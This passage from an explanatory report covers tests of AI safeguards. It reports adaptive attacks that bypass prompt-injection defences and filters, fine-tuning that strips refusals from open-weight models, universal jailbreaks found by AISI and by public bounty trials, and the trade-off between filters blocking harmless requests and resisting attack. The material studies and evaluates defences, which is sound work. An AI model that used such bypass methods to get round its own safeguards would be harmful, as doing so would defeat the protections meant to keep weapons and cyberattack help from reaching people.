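| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Fixed lists of attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly followed each defence's original test.

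Of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel is the closest to a lock with a key. It gives a piece of text to a second model, along with a secret word and an instruction to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains competing instructions, and the system rejects it. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time, and could redirect the main model about as well as if there were no defence. They didn't need the secret word, because they only had to mislead a model about its task.

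MELON provides the study's only direct measurement of how much hiding a design helps. This defence runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden task and checks whether the agent takes the same actions as before. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 percent of the time, and those with full knowledge of the paper and the code succeeded 95 percent of the time. Secrecy would therefore have stopped one in five of the attacks that otherwise worked. This has some value against prompt injection, where each hijacked agent does separate harm. It has much less value against the theft of something people can pass on, such as a film or a dangerous recipe, because a single theft is enough for it to spread. The measurement comes from one defence on one model.

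Model Armor, a Google product, is the only proprietary filter of the four. Attacks got past it more than 90 percent of the time, while they succeeded least often against PIGuard, whose design is public. This is weak evidence against the value of secrecy, since the filters differ in other ways too. The attackers also saw each filter's verdict and confidence score, and a company could withhold the score.

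Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and together they beat all 40. In a subset of cases where the two methods could be compared, the entrants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven because it set hundreds of people against one program, but a company with millions of users also faces many attackers. Entrants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, which gave them far more feedback than the SDMI contestants got.

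Nasr and colleagues want defences that are easy to probe, because automated attacks on language models are still slow and unreliable, and a defence that withstands them can still fall to a clever person. They ask designers to publish their code, give people a simple way to query the defence, and spend time trying to break it themselves. They also ask companies to tell human testers which defences are in place. In Park and Park's terms, these steps lower the cost of examining a system. Even then, Nasr and colleagues write, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

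Nasr and colleagues report little about the resources their attacks required, because they wanted to find out whether the defences could fail at all. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome a defence in a day, the defence isn't secure in the way that a cipher is, though they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their standard is fair for judging a design, but a company may be content to stop people who don't have a cluster.

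At least some later work tests defences against attackers who know the design. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a new defence against prompt injection, gave its attacker a written description of the defence and 200 tries at each case.

Combining several layers may not be enough either. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open filter pipeline that stopped earlier attacks on a set of clearly harmful requests. A staged attack still succeeded in 71 percent of cases, and in 33 percent without any access to the target.

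### Training a safeguard away

Someone who has a model's weights can stop it from refusing without cleverly worded prompts, by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on their own examples.

By 2024 several groups had proposed training methods meant to make safeguards survive further training on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers undid even the best defences within several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights and can use many examples, so the two figures may be closer than they look. The designers and testers also used different attacks and measures of success.

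In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full, specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack, including five with special defences. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93.

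One of the five defended models used TAR, a method from 2024. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model answered only about 18 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version. (Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.)

Defences did help against weaker attacks. When the attacker could use at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could enforce limits like these, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like.

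All these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it, much as a player contains the key to the film. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the knowledge out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

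They then attacked the finished models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier defences, and filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of biological threats after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the Circuit Breakers defence.

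O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, so the method doesn't rely on a secret design or key. Studios can't protect films by leaving out the material they want to protect, because the film is what the buyer has paid for, but most people who use an AI model don't need advanced virology.

An attacker can still supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. They point out that someone who can already find such text may not gain much from the model.

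According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for toxic language or narrow scientific topics, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and Casper were lead authors on both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment of their method.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, have since disputed the result, using the published models. The same model can be written with different numbers, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. The rewritten model gives the same answers, but it may learn faster or slower. They fine-tuned the models for 293 steps, three times each, with these average results:

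| Model | Correct on the questions used for fine-tuning | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' resistance is just an artefact of how O'Brien's team happened to write their text, but their figures don't fully support this. On new questions, rewriting the text reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from about 15 points to 6. Three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining 6 points are real, and 293 steps are only about 3% of 10,000.

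The mathematical argument is stronger. It proves that the amount of information removed from a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because an attacker can choose among equivalent versions of the model. Any guarantee therefore has to hold for the version that learns fastest.

Tampering is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues think even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be a bigger obstacle, but they say nobody knows how big.

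Developers of open-weight models have to find these weaknesses before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls on developers to fine-tune their own models as a determined attacker would and notes that current ready-made safeguards typically fail under tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before releasing it.

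### What a success rate measures

Most of these defences come from research papers, and commercial ones are probably stronger. Nasr and colleagues mainly tested defences one at a time, whereas companies combine refusal training with filters such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and can close an attacker's account. But some academic tests give the defender an unrealistic advantage. McKenzie and colleagues set their filters to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, which few customers would tolerate.

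Researchers usually can't read every answer, so they use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool this model too. An attack program that optimizes for a high score may find answers that the judging model scores highly but that aren't harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their own successes by hand, but larger studies rely mostly on automatic scores.

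A model that stops refusing isn't necessarily dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues let their attack program maximise the harmfulness score without regard to the model's ability, one model's general-knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 percent. The model complied with harmful requests but had probably lost much of the competence needed to help with them.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge rather than refusals, using multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original set, so they removed the questions that models could guess. The revised test still can't show whether a model would help someone do dangerous work in a laboratory. It is easier to assess whether an attacker has broken copy protection, by checking whether the film plays.

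## Tests of AI safeguards in released products

Most companies say little about how the safeguards on their products work. In early 2025, Anthropic published the design of one, called *constitutional classifiers*, and invited the public to attack it. The safeguard is a set of filters around the company's model Claude, built mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Filters made from written rules

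Training a filter requires examples of what to block, but real conversations about building chemical weapons are scarce. Anthropic therefore started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Under these rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Anthropic used a language model to generate many requests and answers from the rules, then trained the filters on them.

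In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them. The tests used 10,000 prompts, according to Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks.

Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, because someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to a series of questions. In the first trial with human attackers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak in a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was hardly fit for sale.

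The prototype survived two months of testing, but participants in a public trial broke a version practical enough for customers in about a week. This version had far fewer false refusals. During the trial, from 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 participants sent it more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels of questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

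Participants could read the paper describing the design, but they didn't have the trained filters and could only send messages and see the responses.

### The second generation

The first filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They checked requests and answers separately, and further testing revealed two kinds of attack in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. In 2026 Anthropic described a replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, with a filter that checks the request and the answer together. The new filter cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but it needed 50 percent more computing than the old filters.

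To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic put a much simpler check, called a probe, in front of the filter. The probe reads some of the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe raises an alarm, the conversation goes to the filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because an alarm alone doesn't lead to a refusal.

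| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the filters read | requests and answers, separately | the whole exchange, and the model's internal activity |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Effect on harmless requests | refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% refused |
| Universal jailbreaks found | one, in the public trial | none when Anthropic published |

The last row is weaker evidence for the safeguards than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. They averaged one attempt every 31 seconds, so many were probably small variations or automated retries, and the total is a poor measure of how many different ideas the testers had.

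Anthropic also measured how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude's score fell from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent under some jailbreaks. Guessing would score 25 percent, since each question has four options. Removing a film's copy protection doesn't degrade the film, but a model that has to work around its own filters may give much worse answers. The drop varied a good deal between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that reduce performance less.

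Anthropic has published the architecture, the costs, the error rates and the general types of attack that worked. It has not published the trained filters, which determine exactly which requests are blocked.

### What the UK's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards for several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers its first two years of testing. In that time, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, unlike some of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests.

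The effort needed to break safeguards had risen, at least for the best-defended products. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

This comparison covers two systems in the field that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that breaking safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, and concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much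 work the company puts into it.

Seven hours is about one working day, which isn't much of an obstacle to anyone determined. AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but argues that they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. The studios' best defence of AACS was also that it only had to delay copying. AISI's argument is stronger in one way, because society can use the delay to build other protections, whereas a studio only gains a few more weeks of sales.

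AISI's later results follow the same pattern. The institute's *Blog* lists a February 2026 post announcing an automated black-box attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's roughly 100 staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

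OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), writes that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. For the same release, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search may well have removed many weaknesses, but it left some that AISI's testers could find within hours.

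AISI's testers often know more than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off parts of the system so that they could test the rest separately. AISI's results are therefore closer to the test Kerckhoffs had in mind, in which the attacker knows the design, and no product is known to have passed that test. They don't show how long an attacker without this access would take to break the safeguards.

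### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on a much more capable model, the first that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity. They include refusal training, real-time monitoring of conversations, later review of accounts, and stricter refusals for users OpenAI considers risky.

Most of the card's jailbreak results measure the refusal training with the other layers switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gap may exist because OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra hadn't just memorised the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

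In tests on biology, Astra gave safe responses to 99.8 percent of the most dangerous requests, compared with 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 2.2 percent of harmless requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1 percent.

OpenAI calls the published account of its safeguards a summary. A fuller internal report contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including some that might help attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on that report when it decided the safeguards were good enough for release, so the public can't check the reasoning behind the decision.

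### A benchmark with secret attacks

Company tests are hard to compare because each company chooses its own prompts and definition of harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has tried to build a common test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the first full results, for eight open-weight models.

The researchers first put 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories, to every model unchanged. They then rewrote the requests using twelve known jailbreak methods and asked again. They dropped the results for one method because the automatic judge could not score it properly. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent with the original requests to 18.65 percent with the rewritten ones.

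Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the *resilience gap*. It is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack, so it measures how much the attacks weaken a model, not how safe the model is. A model that gave unsafe answers to every request, plain or rewritten, would have a gap of zero.

| Category | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience gap |
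|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The safeguards weakened most in the categories where the models had refused most reliably. The low percentages are uncertain, though, because each category has only 192 answers to plain requests, from 24 requests put to eight models. The 1.56 percent for violent crimes is three answers.

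The gap also differed by model size. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since the average over all eight was 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the eight (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for this and can't yet choose between them. A model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. It may misunderstand the rewritten request and answer harmlessly by accident. Or the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer and mark it as safe. The first would be a real defence, though it might also block harmless requests written in an odd style. The other two would mean the test had missed something.

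In any case, the judge often disagreed with human raters. It passed 16.4 percent of the answers they rated unsafe and flagged 37.9 percent of those they rated safe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.65 percent of answers. At those rates, it would have flagged 37.9 percent even if every answer had been safe. The answers that people rated were presumably harder to judge than average. The judge's error rate on the full benchmark is therefore unknown, and a gap of a few points in either direction may mean nothing.

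MLCommons published its general classification of attacks, its scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withheld the specific attacks, the rewritten requests and the judge's configuration. It says the attacks could help people misuse models, and that developers could train their models on a public test and score well without making them any safer. It chose open-weight models for this first version partly to keep its prompts secret, since it could run them without sending the prompts to a company that might keep them. The terms of service of hosted models may also forbid such tests.

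Approved auditors and researchers can see everything under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons built the attacks. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, because the method is public and the secret part is a set of prompts that MLCommons can replace if they leak.

Outside readers still depend on MLCommons to admit its mistakes. Maple and colleagues disclose that they used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to produce one of the attacks, then found that the same model was among the eight they tested. Readers could not have noticed this overlap without access to the attack set, though Maple and colleagues calculate that it could not have changed the model's grade.

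### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how serious each one is, since one that gets a model to swear counts as much as one that helps someone attack a power station. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. According to Kumari, the scale rates a jailbreak on what new capability it gives, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easily others could discover it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

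These four factors closely match those in an earlier draft by Anthropic, which explains how such a score might work. Anthropic scores each factor, adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers no more than the tools they already have do, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

The severity of a jailbreak depends on what else is available as well as on the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for severity, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Film copy protection differs in this respect, since breaking it produces a copied film whatever else is available.

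The fourth factor is discoverability. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a method that is already public, and no points to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. Publishing an attack therefore raises its severity rating. This reasonably describes the immediate risk, but it leaves out what other developers can learn from a published flaw, and a company could use the score to argue against publication.

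### C2PA, a public standard with revocable keys

The AI industry also has a consortium standard that resembles AACS much more closely than any filter does. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which includes camera makers, software companies and AI developers, publishes a specification for *content credentials*, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. They let a viewer check whether a picture came from a particular camera or an AI program, but unlike refusal training, they don't stop a model from doing anything.

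The camera computes a short fingerprint of the picture, adds a statement about its origin and signs both with a secret key. A certificate links this key to the manufacturer. If someone changes the picture afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. Anyone can delete this record, but the picture then has no credentials, like most pictures.

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. The secret key that signs them is stored in the camera, so, as with a disc player, it sits in a device that belongs to a possible adversary. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function would combine an image from another source with a new shot and sign the result as genuine. He didn't need to extract the key or break the signature.

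Nikon suspended its authenticity service in September 2025 and revoked all the certificates it had issued. The failure was in Nikon's implementation and did not weaken the public specification. Keeping the specification secret would not have prevented the failure, because Horshack used the camera's ordinary functions.

Nikon couldn't tell which signed pictures were false, so revocation also took credentials from honest photographers, much as AACS revocation affected honest users. But C2PA has an advantage over discs because a program that checks credentials can look up whether a certificate is still valid, so revocation can affect pictures that already exist.

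### Repairs, records and bans

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can repair its safeguards more easily than Nikon or AACS LA could, because a change to a filter reaches every user at once. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The testers combined these with ordinary hacking methods and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AACS LA took 107 days to revoke the key that leaked in May 2007, and that repair protected only new discs.

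The company also sees the attempts. If each try has a 4.4 percent chance of success, as in Anthropic's tests, and the tries are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. But the failures leave a record, and the company can close the account or tighten the rules for it. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that look risky.

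Attackers can respond by spreading their work across several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI's own threat model includes people who combine harmless-looking steps in this way, as well as stolen accounts of trusted customers. OpenAI plans to use a programme called Daybreak to give verified organisations more freedom to do security work. Their credentials would be something like device keys, because they would unlock more of the model, thieves could steal them and OpenAI could revoke them.

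Central repair also has limits. It blocks a particular attack, and AISI expected more attacks of the same kind against GPT-5.6. It can't take back an answer that someone has already saved and passed on. Developers of open-weight models can't use it at all, so they have to rely on methods such as leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but might not withstand further training.

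### A boundary that nobody can state exactly

AACS has an exact rule: a player without valid keys must not be able to decrypt the film. An AI filter has no such rule. Anthropic came closest when it published a long list of what the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5 should block. It sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block
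- high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which they also block for now
- low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, which they often allow
- benign uses, such as fixing known bugs, which they should allow

Even this list does not settle the hardest cases. Security professionals do the high-risk work every day, and Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what permission. The filter usually can't determine either. One high-risk item covers finding software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, so what counts as high-risk changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

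Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by also blocking requests that may be harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This means some people with honest reasons to ask are refused. Anthropic's newer weapons filters wrongly block only 0.05 percent of harmless requests, but if a hundred requests in a million came from people trying to build a weapon, the filters would also block about 500 harmless ones. Most of the requests they blocked would then be harmless.

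The missing definition also makes failures harder to establish. Anyone can test an extracted player key on a disc, but a company can dispute a reported jailbreak by saying that the answer wasn't dangerous, was on the internet anyway or fell inside the allowed area. The severity scales are partly an attempt to settle such arguments in advance.

### Withholding and publishing

The case for withholding details is stronger for a hosted filter than it was for CSS, because the filter stays on the company's servers and the company can change it after a leak. The filter's trained weights and thresholds also have to serve as a secret key, though an imperfect one. Someone who had them could search for a jailbreak on their own computer without sending the company any suspicious messages. If the company published them, it would lose its two main advantages, which are that it can see attempts and close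 accounts.

MLCommons adds that publication cannot be undone. It therefore judged each item by the worst harm that publishing it might realistically cause, and withheld even individual models' scores in each category of harm. It expects to publish most of those scores once it can attach margins of error, but not the ones for weapons of mass destruction.

The argument for publishing applies mainly to the design, where the risk seems smaller. Anthropic's public trial exposed one universal jailbreak, which the company could study and block. Other developers can learn how to build much cheaper filters from the description of its second-generation system. This matters because AISI found that safeguards vary widely in quality and that some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic, widely known jailbreaks. A competitor that copies a good published design makes its own users safer. Publishing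 the intended boundary, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity, also lets customers see whether a refusal was a mistake.

Outside testing has improved these products, but much of it took place in private. According to Burges Salmon, AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks in several versions of Anthropic's filters, and Anthropic changed the architecture as a result. This supports giving capable outsiders deep access, but it doesn't show that everyone should get the same details.

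Private access lets the company decide who tests its safeguards and what happens after they report a problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite way to report a jailbreak.

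HDCP's licensing body commented on the 2001 paper that broke its system, then extended the same handshake to HDMI. Because the analysis was public, television makers could know what they were buying. A company that buys access to an AI model today can read that testers found universal jailbreaks, but it usually can't find out how well the repairs have held up.
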